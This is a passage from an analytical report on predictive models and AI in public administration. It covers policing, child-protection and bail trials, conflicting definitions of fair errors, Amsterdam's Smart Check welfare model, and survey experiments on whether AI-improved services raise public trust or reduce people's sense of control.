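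Bail judges show a similar pattern. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. This supports limiting overrides, but only where officials know little that the model doesn't.

### Whether following them changes outcomes

In 2012, police in Shreveport, Louisiana, tested whether forecasts would reduce property crime more than ordinary crime maps. According to CEBCP's *Micro Places*, a summary of the trial, two of four high-crime districts and one of two medium-crime districts were randomly assigned to use the forecasts. A model divided these three districts into squares 400 feet across and marked those with at least a 40% chance of a property crime in the next month. Police in the other three districts used maps of recent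 crimes. Both groups had overtime money for extra patrols, so the trial tested the value of the forecasts rather than of patrolling.

The research institute RAND evaluated the trial in 2014 and found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the forecast districts. This is weak evidence that forecasts don't work, because the six districts could be assigned in only 12 ways. Even the best result of the 12 would have had a one in 12 chance of happening by luck.

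The police also didn't carry out the plan consistently. Commanders never held the monthly meetings meant to set a common strategy. In two of the forecast districts, which shared a command, officers patrolled the marked squares in pairs and did not answer routine calls. In the third, officers patrolled the squares alone, between calls. Over the first four months, property crime fell by 35% in the first two districts compared with their control districts, but did not change significantly in the third. By the end, monthly staff time had fallen by more than 60%, and the reduction in crime had faded too.

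The reduction does not prove that forecasts work when the police use them properly, because officers working just as hard from an ordinary map might have achieved the same result. The marked squares hardly changed from month to month, and RAND suggests that the forecasts may have added too little to conventional crime analysis to make a difference.

Mohler et al. (2015) reported better results from a different model and design, in which the areas chosen for patrol changed during the experiment. Their forecasts predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as a dedicated analyst did. Patrols based on the forecasts reduced crime by 7.4% on average, while patrols based on the analyst's predictions had no significant effect. This difference doesn't prove that the forecasts were better at reducing crime, since a real effect can fail to reach significance when the estimate is imprecise.

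The strongest recent evidence of success with predictive models comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681 in an American county where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The teams have only minutes for each report and investigate about 30%. For randomly chosen families, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of entering foster care within two years, calculated from past child welfare records. Workers consulted the score in at least 73% of these decisions and were free to ignore it.

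Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The overall rate of investigation stayed the same, so the benefit seems to have come from better choices about which cases to investigate. Workers did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that the score saved them from searching through family history, so they could concentrate on what had changed.

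Grimon and Mills also estimated how well the model would have done on its own. They couldn't test this directly because letting the model decide was legally and practically impossible. They concluded that workers who had the score probably did better than the score alone would have, the opposite of the result for the bail judges. A likely reason is that the social workers knew about the new allegation, which was important information the model lacked.

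This trial is more convincing because Grimon and Mills measured outcomes with hospital records, which are separate from the child protection agency's own decisions. The model predicts foster care placement, which the agency heavily influences, so counting placements might have measured little more than how often the agency agreed with its own tool. The trial covers only one county, though, and other agencies may use a similar score less well.

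### Two definitions of fair errors

People mean at least two things when they ask for a model's errors to be fair. One is equal error rates, where the model wrongly flags the same share of people with correct claims in each group and misses the same share of people with incorrect claims. The other is that a score means the same thing for every group, so a flag is equally likely to be right whichever group a person belongs to.

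Both sound reasonable, but a model usually can't satisfy both. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 claims from each of two groups, and 20% of claims are wrong in group A and 10% in group B. At first, the model flags 80% of wrong claims and 10% of correct ones in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B, same error rates | Group B, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims flagged | 160 of 200 | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
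| Correct claims flagged | 80 of 800 | 90 of 900 | 30 of 900 |
| Share of correct claims flagged | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Share of wrong claims missed | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Share of flags that are right | 67% | 47% | 67% |

When the error rates are the same in both groups, a flag is right 67% of the time in group A but only 47% of the time in group B. The agency can fix this by raising the threshold for group B, as in the last column. A flag is then equally likely to be right in both groups, but an honest person in group A is three times as likely to be flagged as an honest person in group B.

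The same thing happens with other numbers. If a share $r$ of a group's claims are wrong, and the model flags a share $t$ of the wrong claims and a share $f$ of the correct ones, then the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{rt}{rt + (1-r)f}$$

When $t$ and $f$ are the same for both groups, this share is higher in the group with the higher $r$. A model can meet both definitions only if wrong claims are equally common in both groups or it never flags a correct claim ($f = 0$). Real models do flag some correct claims, so an agency has to choose between the definitions when wrong claims are more common in one group.

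The choice should depend on what a flag leads to. If it leads to a stressful investigation, honest people have good reason to care most about their chance of being flagged. If it only helps an officer decide which file to open first, it may matter more that the flag means the same for everyone.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, Amsterdam tried harder than most cities to build a fair model for welfare checks. The city wanted to flag fewer applicants for investigation while finding a greater share of real errors. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the resulting model, Smart Check, which scored applicants on 15 characteristics, such as their assets and whether they had received benefits before, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations.

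As safeguards, the city chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, consulted its data protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte, and listed the system in the Dutch Algorithm Register, where it told residents it had analysed the model for bias. It also consulted a council of benefit recipients and advocates, which got some variables removed but still opposed the project. The council argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

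The city also gave outsiders access to the model and its results. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original version.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
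| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and against Dutch applicants by the last. The figures imply that investigators had judged about 60% of the non-Dutch applications in the data worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. Non-Dutch applicants may have made more mistakes, perhaps because the forms were harder for them, or investigators may have judged them more harshly. The city admitted that these judgements were partly subjective.

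Amsterdam decided to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. An investigator can demand bank statements or visit someone's home, and the city wanted to spread that burden evenly across the groups.

To do this, the city reweighted the training data, in which every past case normally counts the same. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it made those from people with non-Western nationalities count for less and those from people with Western nationalities count for more. It did the reverse among applications that hadn't deserved investigation. The model then learned from data in which the two groups differed less in how often their applications had deserved investigation.

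On earlier applications, the original model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with non-Western nationalities as other applicants. Reweighting made the rates almost equal, but it substantially widened the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong. The original model also wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and reweighting increased that difference. The city hadn't noticed because its bias tests didn't look at whether applicants had children.

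In the summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. It was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. In the first tests, it had wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants and men more often. The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation.

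The extra flags probably came from a threshold that was too low, since more than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. Lighthouse Reports found the reversed bias harder to explain. Some of it could be chance, because there were only 1,600 applications, split into several groups.

The city ended the pilot in November 2023, after spending roughly €500,000 on the project and paying Deloitte another €35,000. Applications went back to caseworkers, who were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals according to the city's own analysis, so dropping the model didn't make the process unbiased. Still, the pilot served its purpose, because the city discovered the problems after 1,600 applications instead of after years of use.

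### How to evaluate a predictive programme

Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, criticize researchers for often stopping once a model is in use, without rigorously checking whether it helped. Checking this requires measuring how well staff do without the model, including whom they wrongly flag. Amsterdam did this, but few agencies do. Agencies should also compare the model with a very simple rule. Wilder and Zhou cite several studies in which a single variable predicted about as well as complex machine learning, and a simple rule is much easier for a small agency to maintain.

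The agency then needs a fair comparison. It can randomly choose which cases come with a score, as in the child protection trial. If that is impractical, it can introduce the model district by district in random order and use the districts still waiting as the comparison. Both groups should have the same staff hours and the same instructions for handling flagged cases, which didn't happen in Shreveport. Amsterdam's pilot may have lacked a direct comparison. The Pulitzer Center reports that a caseworker reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model had replaced that review.

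Evaluations of a model should use outcomes recorded by someone other than the staff whose work it directs. Hospital records and laboratory tests are good sources. Citations are worse, because an inspector who guesses that a restaurant is high on the list may look harder for violations. Chicago's inspectors didn't see the scores, but they could have guessed them from the order of their schedules.

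Finally, the agency has to count the people it wrongly flags in each group and record how the flag harmed them, such as by leaving them without a payment for weeks. Amsterdam began humanely by having its experts re-examine the applications that the model had flagged before the pilot, with no consequences for the applicants.

However, checking only flagged cases doesn't show how many wrong ones the model missed. Suppose a model flags 500 of 10,000 claims and 300 of those turn out to be wrong, so 60% of the flags were correct. If officials also check 200 of the unflagged claims at random and find that 8 of them, or 4%, are wrong, that suggests about 380 wrong claims among the 9,500 unflagged ones. The model would then have caught 300 of roughly 680 wrong claims, or fewer than half, while wrongly flagging 200 people, about 2% of those whose claims were correct.

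## Whether better services raise trust in government

Governments often hope that AI will make people trust them more as well as save time and money. The performance argument for this has four premises:

1. AI improves a public service.
2. People who use the service notice the improvement.
3. They credit the government for it.
4. That credit grows into general trust in the government.

The OECD calls better services one of the most direct ways for AI to raise trust. This argument depends on AI improving services, and the evidence on complaint lines and inspections shows that it does so for some services but not others.

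Even if all four premises are partly true, the overall effect on trust can be small. Suppose a city uses AI to speed up parking permits, and 1,000 people apply. If 600 of them notice the improvement, 300 of those credit the city, and 60 of those come to trust it more in general, trust has risen among 6% of applicants. Residents who don't need a permit may never hear about the change.

### Whether people notice

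People judge a service partly by what they expected. Someone who expects a passport to take six weeks will be pleased to get it in three. Next time, three weeks will seem normal, and a four-week wait will annoy them even though it is faster than the old service. An improvement may therefore raise people's satisfaction only for a while, but it also raises the standard by which they judge later failures. The OECD's *Day-to-day interactions with public institutions and their implications for trust* (2026) suggests that high satisfaction may be hiding how much everyday services would matter to trust if they got worse.

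Some evidence suggests that people notice good service. Across the OECD countries surveyed, 68% of recent users of administrative services were satisfied with them, compared with 61% of people without recent contact. Speed and ease of access were the strongest predictors of satisfaction, and AI could improve both. But one improvement doesn't always change people's overall view, even when they notice it. In Greece, the share of recent users satisfied with the speed of service rose by four percentage points between 2023 and 2025, while the public's overall satisfaction stayed at about 50%.

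Some of the most useful improvements to services are nearly impossible for residents to notice. Goldsmith and Swope want cities to use sensors and AI to fix problems before residents have to report them. But if the city keeps a water pipe from bursting, residents may not know there was anything to thank it for. Describing AI's benefits in survey experiments can raise trust, but participants then learn of improvements they might never have noticed on their own.

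### Who gets the credit

Residents who notice a better service may credit the company that built it. In *Building trust through messaging and new e-government services in Kenya*, Chen, Kombo and colleagues studied My County Hub, an online portal where Kenyans can pay for parking, business permits and local land taxes. Safaricom, Kenya's largest telecoms company, was developing the portal with county governments. In early 2024, 11,290 people in and around Nairobi read that it came from their county government, from Safaricom, or from both. Before reading this, they trusted Safaricom more than their county government (3.52 versus 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4).

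The researchers looked for trust transfer, in which people trust the county more because a company they trust is willing to work with it, but didn't find it. People who read about the partnership trusted their county no more than people who read about the county alone. Those who read only about Safaricom trusted the county less, but they were more willing to use the portal and five percentage points more likely to ask for more information. Chen and colleagues think some people saw the company as a substitute for the government. The lower trust was mostly among people who already distrusted their county.

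"Less" here means less than in the group that read about the county alone. Trust was higher after reading than before in all three groups, rising from 3.15 to 3.23 overall, so on average the Safaricom message seems to have produced a smaller gain, not a loss. The overall rise is hard to interpret because every group read about a new portal, and people may answer a question about trust differently the second time they see it.

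People who already trusted both the company and the county did trust the county more after reading about the partnership. A partnership may therefore help a government most among people who already trust it. The sample was unusual, since over 90% of participants were under 35 and 70% were men. Participants also only read an announcement, so the experiment can't show whom they would credit after using the portal for a year.

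Earlier studies reviewed by Chen and colleagues found that working with outside partners can lower or raise people's opinion of their government. Ugandans rated their local government's performance lower after learning that a private body was paying charities to carry out public projects. Bangladeshis had more confidence in their local government after learning that the American aid agency USAID funded health clinics, perhaps because they credited officials with attracting the money. A government that buys its AI from a well-known company could face either reaction.

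### Repaired pavements in Buenos Aires

In *Broken Cities*, Trucco (2017) worked with the Buenos Aires city government to study how people respond to a real improvement. Trucco took unresolved complaints about broken pavements and randomly chose which ones the city would repair first. The experiment ran from September 2015 to January 2016, with 509 blocks in the repair group and 587 in the comparison group. The city completed 91% of the planned repairs. The experiment did not involve AI, but it tests what residents do when a city responds to complaints, whatever technology the city uses.

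In the following month, residents filed about 20% more complaints about other problems on the repaired blocks and those next to them. The new complaints came from other residents, most of whom had not complained in about the previous two and a half years. The original complainants contacted the city again only about faults in the repair. They had waited 270 days on average, which may have made them less willing to contact the city about other problems.

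Trucco argues that the repairs made residents more confident that the city would respond, rather than just reminding them of other broken things. The effect was smaller where the city had taken longer to act on the original complaint. In separate records from 2012 and 2013, repairs that answered residents' requests led to more complaints nearby, but repairs that officials started themselves did not, and neither did work by gas, water and electricity companies, whose crews wore different uniforms from the city's. This supports the second premise and part of the third, because residents seem to have noticed the repairs and connected them with the government. The evidence from the older records is weaker because those repairs weren't randomly assigned.

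The experiment did not measure trust, and more complaints don't necessarily mean more of it. In Trucco's account, a resident complains if

$$v(p_1 - p_0) > c$$

where $v$ is the value of a repair to the resident, $c$ is the cost of complaining, $p_1$ is the chance of a repair after a complaint, and $p_0$ is the chance of one without a complaint. Suppose a repair is worth $100 to someone and complaining costs them $5 worth of effort. If they think a complaint would raise the chance of a repair from 10% to 12%, it is worth only $2 to them, so they don't bother. After seeing a neighbour's pavement repaired, they may think it would raise the chance to 30%. Complaining is then worth $20.

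But the resident might also start to trust the city to find broken pavements by itself, and put the chance of a repair without a complaint at 28%. Complaining would then be worth only $2 again, and they would stay silent. A person who believes the city acts only when someone complains has a good reason to complain but little reason to trust it otherwise. Trucco's results are good evidence that repairs encourage people to ask for things, and suggestive evidence that people come to expect an answer. They don't show whether anyone became more willing to rely on the city in other matters, such as taxes or policing. The increase in complaints also faded after a month.

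### From satisfaction to general trust

The main evidence for the fourth premise is a correlation. The OECD found that trust in the civil service was 5.4 percentage points higher, and trust in local government 4.1 points higher, among people who were more satisfied with administrative services. According to the OECD's *Technical details about the data collection and regression analysis*, such figures compare people whose satisfaction differs by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers are spread) but who are similar in background and in 26 other opinions about government.

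One standard deviation is a big difference. If it were 2.5 points on the survey's 0-to-10 scale, a person who rated services at 7.5 instead of 5 might have a 55.4% chance of trusting the civil service instead of 50%. An AI system that raised everyone's satisfaction by a quarter of a point would then raise the share of people who trust the civil service by only about half a percentage point, even if satisfaction caused the whole difference in trust.

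Better services may not explain all of the link between satisfaction and trust, because trust can also affect satisfaction. If two people each wait three weeks for a passport, the one who trusts the civil service may assume officials were checking the application carefully, and so rate the service higher than the one who assumes they were idle. The OECD warns that its results don't show cause and effect and that the relationship probably runs both ways.

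The regression could also understate the effect of good service. A quick and polite reply might raise someone's trust in the civil service by convincing them that officials are fair. Comparing only people with the same opinion of officials' fairness would remove this part of the effect.

Chen and colleagues cite stronger evidence from randomised experiments and similar studies. In one study, people trusted their local government more after reading about its commitments to expand after-school care, bus routes and other services. In another, people who lived near newly renovated health centres trusted the government more. Better services therefore sometimes raise trust, at least when the improvement is large and visible, but software that sorts applications is much harder to see than a renovated health centre.

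National trends are less encouraging. According to the OECD, satisfaction with administrative services rose in all four of these countries between 2023 and 2025, but trust in government clearly rose in only one.

| | Trust in national government, 2023 and 2025 | Trust in national civil service, 2023 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 46%, 51% | 50%, 60% |
| Denmark | 44%, 44% | 44%, 43% |
| France | 34%, 22% | 54%, 51% |
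| Luxembourg | 56%, 55% | 57%, 58% |

In France, satisfaction with these services rose from 52% to 59%, according to the OECD (2026), while trust in the national government fell by 12 points. Parliament had voted out two French governments in the year before the survey, which probably mattered more to people than the quality of services. Trust might have fallen further with worse services, so services may still have an effect, but the French case shows that politics can easily outweigh it.

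Everyday services matter more for trust in local government and the civil service than for trust in national government. Trust in national government depends much more on how people think it handles complex policy, such as whether it uses good evidence and balances the interests of different generations. AI that speeds up permits may therefore raise trust in local government more than in national government.

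### Goldsmith's responsive city

Stephen Goldsmith, a Harvard professor and former mayor of Indianapolis, has turned the argument that better services raise trust into advice for cities. In *The Responsive City Cycle*, Goldsmith and Gardner (2022) proposed a loop in which a city listens to residents, works out what they want and acts on it, earning trust that encourages them to take part again. Goldsmith and Swope argue that AI now strengthens nearly every step, for instance by summarising thousands of comments or letting staff ask questions about city data in plain English.

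Goldsmith and Swope's main example is Sugar Land's subsidised vans. The 50% rise in satisfaction with public transport is some evidence that residents noticed the new service. But the improvement came from the vans, and the city found the problem through surveys it could have run without AI. A transport company provided the service with the city, and Goldsmith and Swope don't report whom residents credited or whether residents trusted the city more. The satisfaction figures also come from surveys on a platform from Zencity, a company that profits when cities pay to gather residents' views this way.

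Goldsmith and Swope accept that trust won't follow automatically. They recommend that cities use "trust-based indicators" instead of counting filled potholes, but their example of such an indicator is residents' satisfaction with their roads. A driver can be satisfied with the roads and still think the mayor is corrupt, so cities that want to know whether the cycle builds trust would have to ask about trust separately.

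Their advice to tell residents which comments led to a decision is more promising because it could help people connect an improvement with the government. It also fits the finding from Buenos Aires that repairs prompted more complaints when residents had requested the repairs. Data-Smart City Solutions' *The Responsive Cities Network* describes a three-year programme to help ten communities use data and generative AI to serve residents better and strengthen trust. If the communities started at different times and surveyed trust throughout, the programme could test Goldsmith's claim much better than Sugar Land does.

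### Smart-city spending in Hong Kong

Governments may also invest in technology to appear more legitimate. Hartley writes in *State-society relations and government technology* that smart-city projects appear to play a growing part in the Hong Kong government's efforts to do this. In 2019, the government set aside HK$1 billion for a Smart Traffic Fund. That October and November, after months of street protests, interviewers phoned 1,017 residents to ask about smart cities.

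Most respondents (57%) agreed that Hong Kong should aspire to be a smart city, but 46% were unwilling to pay more tax for one. About half (51%) thought a smart city could improve their quality of life, while only 22% thought government policies could. Many people seem to have liked the idea of a smart city without much faith in the government that would have to build it. The interviewers deliberately didn't define "smart city", so respondents may have had different things in mind.

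Most respondents (54%) also disagreed that the government was good at keeping them informed about its smart-city policies. People who felt better informed were more supportive, and Hartley concludes that clear and credible communication can strengthen the legitimacy of these projects. But people may also feel better informed because they are supportive.

The survey measured support for smart cities, not trust in the government or belief in its right to rule. Someone could want better traffic lights and still join the protests, which had begun over a plan to allow extradition to mainland China and grown to include demands for universal suffrage. The Smart Traffic Fund might have shortened journeys, but it did not give people more say in choosing their government.

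## Why people feel a loss of control when government uses AI

A better service can increase trust in a government but leave people feeling that they have less say. Perceived control is a person's sense that citizens can still influence the decisions that govern them, and it can change separately from trust. An airline passenger may trust the pilot without having any control over the plane, and a voter who distrusts the government may still feel in control because there is an election next month.

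### Delegating to someone you can't watch

Principal–agent theory studies what happens when one party, the principal, gives a task to another, the agent, whom it can't fully observe. For example, a car owner who is billed for new brakes can't easily tell whether the old ones were worn out. This is a problem because the mechanic knows more about brakes than the owner and has different interests, since the mechanic earns more by replacing them.

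Checks and penalties can keep an agent honest, but weaker checks require heavier penalties. For example, a garage might earn £200 from an unnecessary repair but have to refund the money and pay a fine if caught. If checks catch one unnecessary repair in ten, the fine must exceed £1,800 for cheating to lose money on average, but if they catch half, it only has to exceed £200.

Representative democracy depends on a chain of such relationships. *Delegation and Accountability* (Strøm, Müller and Bergman, 2003) studies four links in 17 West European countries: from voters to members of parliament, from parliament to the prime minister and cabinet, within the cabinet, and from ministers to civil servants. In theory, someone who objects to how the tax office works can put pressure on it through all four links, though very indirectly.

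AI adds links to the chain of delegation in government. *New development* (2026), an article on AI in public administration, describes three relationships in which delegation can go wrong: between a person and the AI system they use, between senior officials and junior ones who work with AI, and between a government and the private firm that builds its AI. In principal-agent theory, an "agent" is anyone or anything that acts for a principal, so the word covers clerks as well as AI agents that plan and carry out tasks. Sandri and Novelli, in *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy*, also count both AI systems and the companies that provide them as agents, and say the public can't fully monitor or challenge them.

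The theory fits the company better than its software. A company may profit from hiding a fault in its product, and a government can respond by withholding payment. Financial penalties have no effect on a fraud model, but it can still produce results that parliament didn't want, for instance because its developers trained it on biased investigations. An agency therefore has to monitor what the model does and be able to stop using it.

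Public agencies are often poorly organised to supervise AI agents. In *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) argue that traditional oversight relies on separate compliance units that approve a system at particular moments, whereas AI agents need continuous supervision. An agent could take thousands of actions between approvals.

### Three ways to lose control

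Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) used principal–agent theory to identify three problems that could make people feel they are losing control of a government that uses AI.

- **Assessability** is whether anyone can work out how the system reaches its decisions. If a tax office doesn't know why its model rejects some returns, the minister can't explain it to parliament either.
- **Dependency** is a reliance on AI that the government can no longer reverse. If the office lays off most of its tax officials, ten years later there may be too few people who know how to check a return, and the office will have to keep the system even if it works badly.
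- **Contestability** is a real possibility for an affected person to challenge a decision and have it changed. A right to object is worth little if an overworked official approves whatever the AI proposes.

Solving one problem doesn't necessarily solve the others. A claimant who wins an appeal regains some control over their own case, but parliament may still be unable to replace the system that produced the wrong decision.

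None of these three problems is unique to AI. Officials can give vague reasons, agencies can depend on one consultancy for decades, and appeals were slow long before machine learning. In some cases, AI could make decisions easier to assess. Outside researchers found the flaw in Chicago's restaurant model because the city had published its code and data. They could not have checked a human inspector's intuition in the same way.

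### The UK experiment

Wuttke and colleagues tested how people react when they hear about these problems. They recruited 1,201 people in the UK from the online panel Prolific, matched to the population by sex, age and political affiliation, and analysed the answers of 1,198. Each person read three short texts, in random order, about how their country might process tax returns, approve welfare benefits and decide who gets bail. They had to stay on each text for at least 30 seconds.

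For each policy area, people were randomly assigned to read one of five versions of a text. In the first, officials or judges did the work with little or no help from software. In the second, AI did much of the work and brought benefits such as faster refunds and lower costs. The other three repeated those benefits, and each added a paragraph about one of the three problems.

After each text, people rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with four statements. Two measured trust that the government always acts in its citizens' best interests and that it makes quick and good decisions. The other two measured the feeling of lost control, one for citizens as a group ("we are losing control over the important decisions of government") and one for the individual (anonymous forces make the decisions that affect the respondent's life).

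| What people read | Trust in government | Sense of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Humans do the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI brings benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| Benefits, but the state depends on AI | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| Benefits, but decisions are hard to challenge | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| Benefits, but nobody knows how the AI decides | 2.66 | 5.43 |

Reading about the benefits raised trust by half a point but also increased the sense of lost control by 0.36. Wuttke and colleagues had predicted the rise in trust before collecting the data but had made no prediction about the effect on control, so that finding is more exploratory.

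Adding any one of the problems lowered trust by about a point compared with the benefits alone, to below its level in the human version. The sense of lost control rose to about 5.4. In the human version, 45.4% of answers on control were above the midpoint of the scale, compared with 81.6% in the dependency version.

People also said whether the state should use more AI, less AI or about the same amount. After reading the human version, 45.4% wanted more. After reading the version with only benefits, 23% wanted more, probably because the government in that version already used a lot of AI. After reading the versions with a problem, between 65.6% and 70.5% wanted less.

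The paper thus gives 45.4% for two different quantities. One may be a copying error, though both are plausible. The paper's separate models for tax, welfare and bail imply that roughly 44% wanted more AI after the human version. The average score of 4.14 for lost control is also consistent with slightly under half the answers being above the midpoint of 4.

Some effects were weaker for welfare than overall. The paragraphs on dependency and contestability lowered trust by only 0.24 and 0.20, which could be due to chance, and reading about the benefits alone had no clear effect on the sense of control. But reading about the benefits raised trust more for welfare (0.67) than for tax (0.41) or bail (0.38). People who read about the human welfare office had learned that a standard application often takes four to six weeks and that delays cause hardship, so they may have been more willing to accept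 an alternative.

### Why benefits might reduce the sense of control

Wuttke and colleagues suggest that people may find AI's impersonal nature alien. They compare this to the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel about robots that look almost human.

Their pilot study of 301 people suggests a simpler explanation, that people may have worked out some of the dependency for themselves. As intended, the text about dependency raised agreement by 1.57 points that the government could no longer function effectively without AI. But the text that mentioned only benefits also raised agreement, by 0.81 points. It is reasonable to infer dependency from the benefits, because if AI checks every tax return first, the government may not keep paying all the officials who used to do it.

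The gain in trust is harder to attribute to AI, because the survey described the human-run service unflatteringly. Some respondents read about bored tax officials making mistakes and tired judges giving inconsistent decisions, while others read about AI with no faults. Part of the half-point gain may reflect a preference for a good service over a bad one. Respondents also rated one of the trust statements, about "quick" decisions, just after reading that AI had made the service faster.

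For *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Social Trust in American Institutions*, Collins and Jones (2023) surveyed separate samples of Americans between July 2020 and April 2021. They asked how much respondents trusted the people in charge of an institution to do what is best for society. In some questions, they added that the institution used AI systems, without describing any benefits or risks.

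| Trust in the people in charge, from 1 to 7 | AI not mentioned | AI mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Police precincts | 4.53 | 3.73 |
| Hospitals | 4.38 | 4.02 |
| Companies | 3.76 | 3.34 |
| Government agencies | 3.05 | 3.24 |

Mentioning AI lowered trust in three institutions and slightly raised it in government agencies. Collins and Jones suggest that Americans may trust their government even less than they trust AI. Another survey might not find the small rise, but trust in the police fell so much that AI is unlikely to have the same effect on trust in every public body. Respondents may also have imagined facial recognition when asked about the police and a more routine use of AI when asked about a government agency.

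### What the warnings contained

The UK texts about problems were strongly worded and described failures as well as risks. In the tax text on dependency, the AI had recently made systematic errors for self-employed people, and nobody left in the office could find the cause. The text on contestability called the tax office a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus" and described an "anonymous machine" making the important decisions. Shortly afterwards, respondents rated whether "anonymous forces" control their lives, so some of the effect may come from the similar wording.

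The three warnings also overlapped. The tax text on contestability mentioned staff cuts, which are central to dependency, and the text on dependency mentioned decisions that seem "non-transparent". All three had similar effects, which might mean that the problems matter about equally to people, or that almost any alarming paragraph would have had a similar effect.

A more important gap is that nobody read about a human office with the same faults. If people had read about tax officials who ignore objections and rated their sense of lost control at 5.2, most of the rise from 4.14 to the AI version's 5.36 would come from being unable to object, whoever makes the decision. If they had rated the human office at 4.4, most of the rise would come from the use of AI. In the first case, a government should improve its appeals, with or without AI. In the second, it would have a reason to keep humans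 in charge even if the appeals work well.

The experiment is good evidence that vivid descriptions of these problems make people feel less in control, but it is a poor guide to how much less in control they would feel under a real system. The respondents were volunteers on a paid panel who answered right after reading about an imagined system. Each also read three texts, so an alarming one about bail may have affected how they read the next one about tax.

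### Failure by success

Wuttke and colleagues worry about a pattern they call "failure by success". A government starts using AI for routine work, the service gets faster and the public is pleased. The government then uses AI more widely and employs fewer staff. Decisions become harder to assess, reverse or challenge, and trust falls as the public finds out. By then, the officials who could have taken the work back may have left.

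The experiment supports the beginning and end of this sequence, but doesn't test the middle. People trusted the government more after reading about benefits and less after reading about problems. Wuttke and colleagues couldn't survey a future public that knows more about AI, so they used the text about problems as a substitute for that knowledge. A future public might also hear about successful appeals or independent audits, and an agency could avoid much of the dependency by continuing to train people to do the work. The pattern is a plausible risk, but the experiment doesn't show that it is inevitable.

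The early success isn't guaranteed either. In *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government*, König (2023) found that Germans were sceptical overall about using AI in politics. A government that uses AI for political decisions may therefore start with little public support, although people could still welcome faster tax refunds.

People can also worry about AI before it causes problems. *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* (LMU, 2026) describes research by LMU Munich and the University of Vienna on the belief that AI replaces human workers. The more strongly people believed this, the less satisfied they were with democracy, even though AI had so far had only a limited effect on jobs. The research presents this link as causal. It concerns employment, but people could also lose faith in government AI because of what they expect it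 to do.

Collins and Jones suggest that the loss of trust may shrink as AI becomes more common, perhaps because people get used to it. They mention an earlier observation that few people object to the algorithms that forecast the weather. The comparison is limited, because a wrong forecast doesn't stop anyone's benefits, as a wrong government decision can.

### Experience and information

The last step of "failure by success" depends on how people learn about AI's problems, which might be from their own dealings with it or from what they read and hear. Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv tested both in an experiment with more than 1,500 American workers, summarised in King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026).

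The fieldwork began in February 2023 on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Workers first said whether they supported using algorithms instead of humans for public decisions, such as where to send police patrols, who should get food stamps and whom to release on parole. They could then do a second job for the same employer. One version paid $3 and supposedly suited people who were good at seeing the bigger picture, while the other paid $1.

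Three days later, some workers were told that an algorithm had assigned them to one of these jobs, and others that someone in human resources had. In fact, both the job and the explanation were assigned at random. Everyone did the same work, which was to read eight short comments by experts and rate how positive or negative each one was. For some workers, seven of the eight comments were favourable to AI. For others, seven were critical of it, and a third group read comments about fashion. Four to seven days after the job, another survey, apparently from a different employer, asked the workers about public decisions again.

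Being assigned a job by an algorithm rather than a human made no detectable difference to workers' views on government use of AI in decisions such as parole and food stamps. This was true even of workers the algorithm had turned down for the better-paid job. Yet 73% of those assigned by an algorithm correctly remembered this, and as a group they were less satisfied with the assignment and put less effort into the work than those assigned by a human.

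The comments changed the workers' views on some uses of AI. Compared with workers who read about fashion, those who read favourable comments were 12 percentage points more likely to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, and those who read critical comments were 8 points less likely. Views on parole and other punishments of individuals, the uses people had liked least from the start, hardly changed.

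Workers who were initially sceptical became more supportive after reading favourable comments, and those who were initially supportive became less so after reading critical ones. Critical comments had little effect on workers who were already sceptical.

This is partial evidence for the last step of "failure by success", because information about AI's risks can lower support, sometimes for days. But favourable comments had a somewhat larger effect than critical ones, whereas in the UK experiment a single problem outweighed all the benefits. The UK warnings were more dramatic and described a specific government office, which may explain the difference. If views can move in both directions, a government that loses support might regain it by fixing the problem and showing that it has done so.

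The American experiment measured support for using AI in public decisions, not trust in government or people's sense of control, so it can't confirm that knowing about AI's problems destroys trust.

The finding about experience also has a narrow basis. The stakes were only an extra $2, and participants were dealing with an employer on a website rather than a government. Someone who loses their housing benefit because of a faulty model might well change their mind about government AI, and a public scandal could change the minds of people it didn't directly affect. Margalit and Raviv suggest studying people whom an AI system has approved or refused for a visa, permit or benefit.

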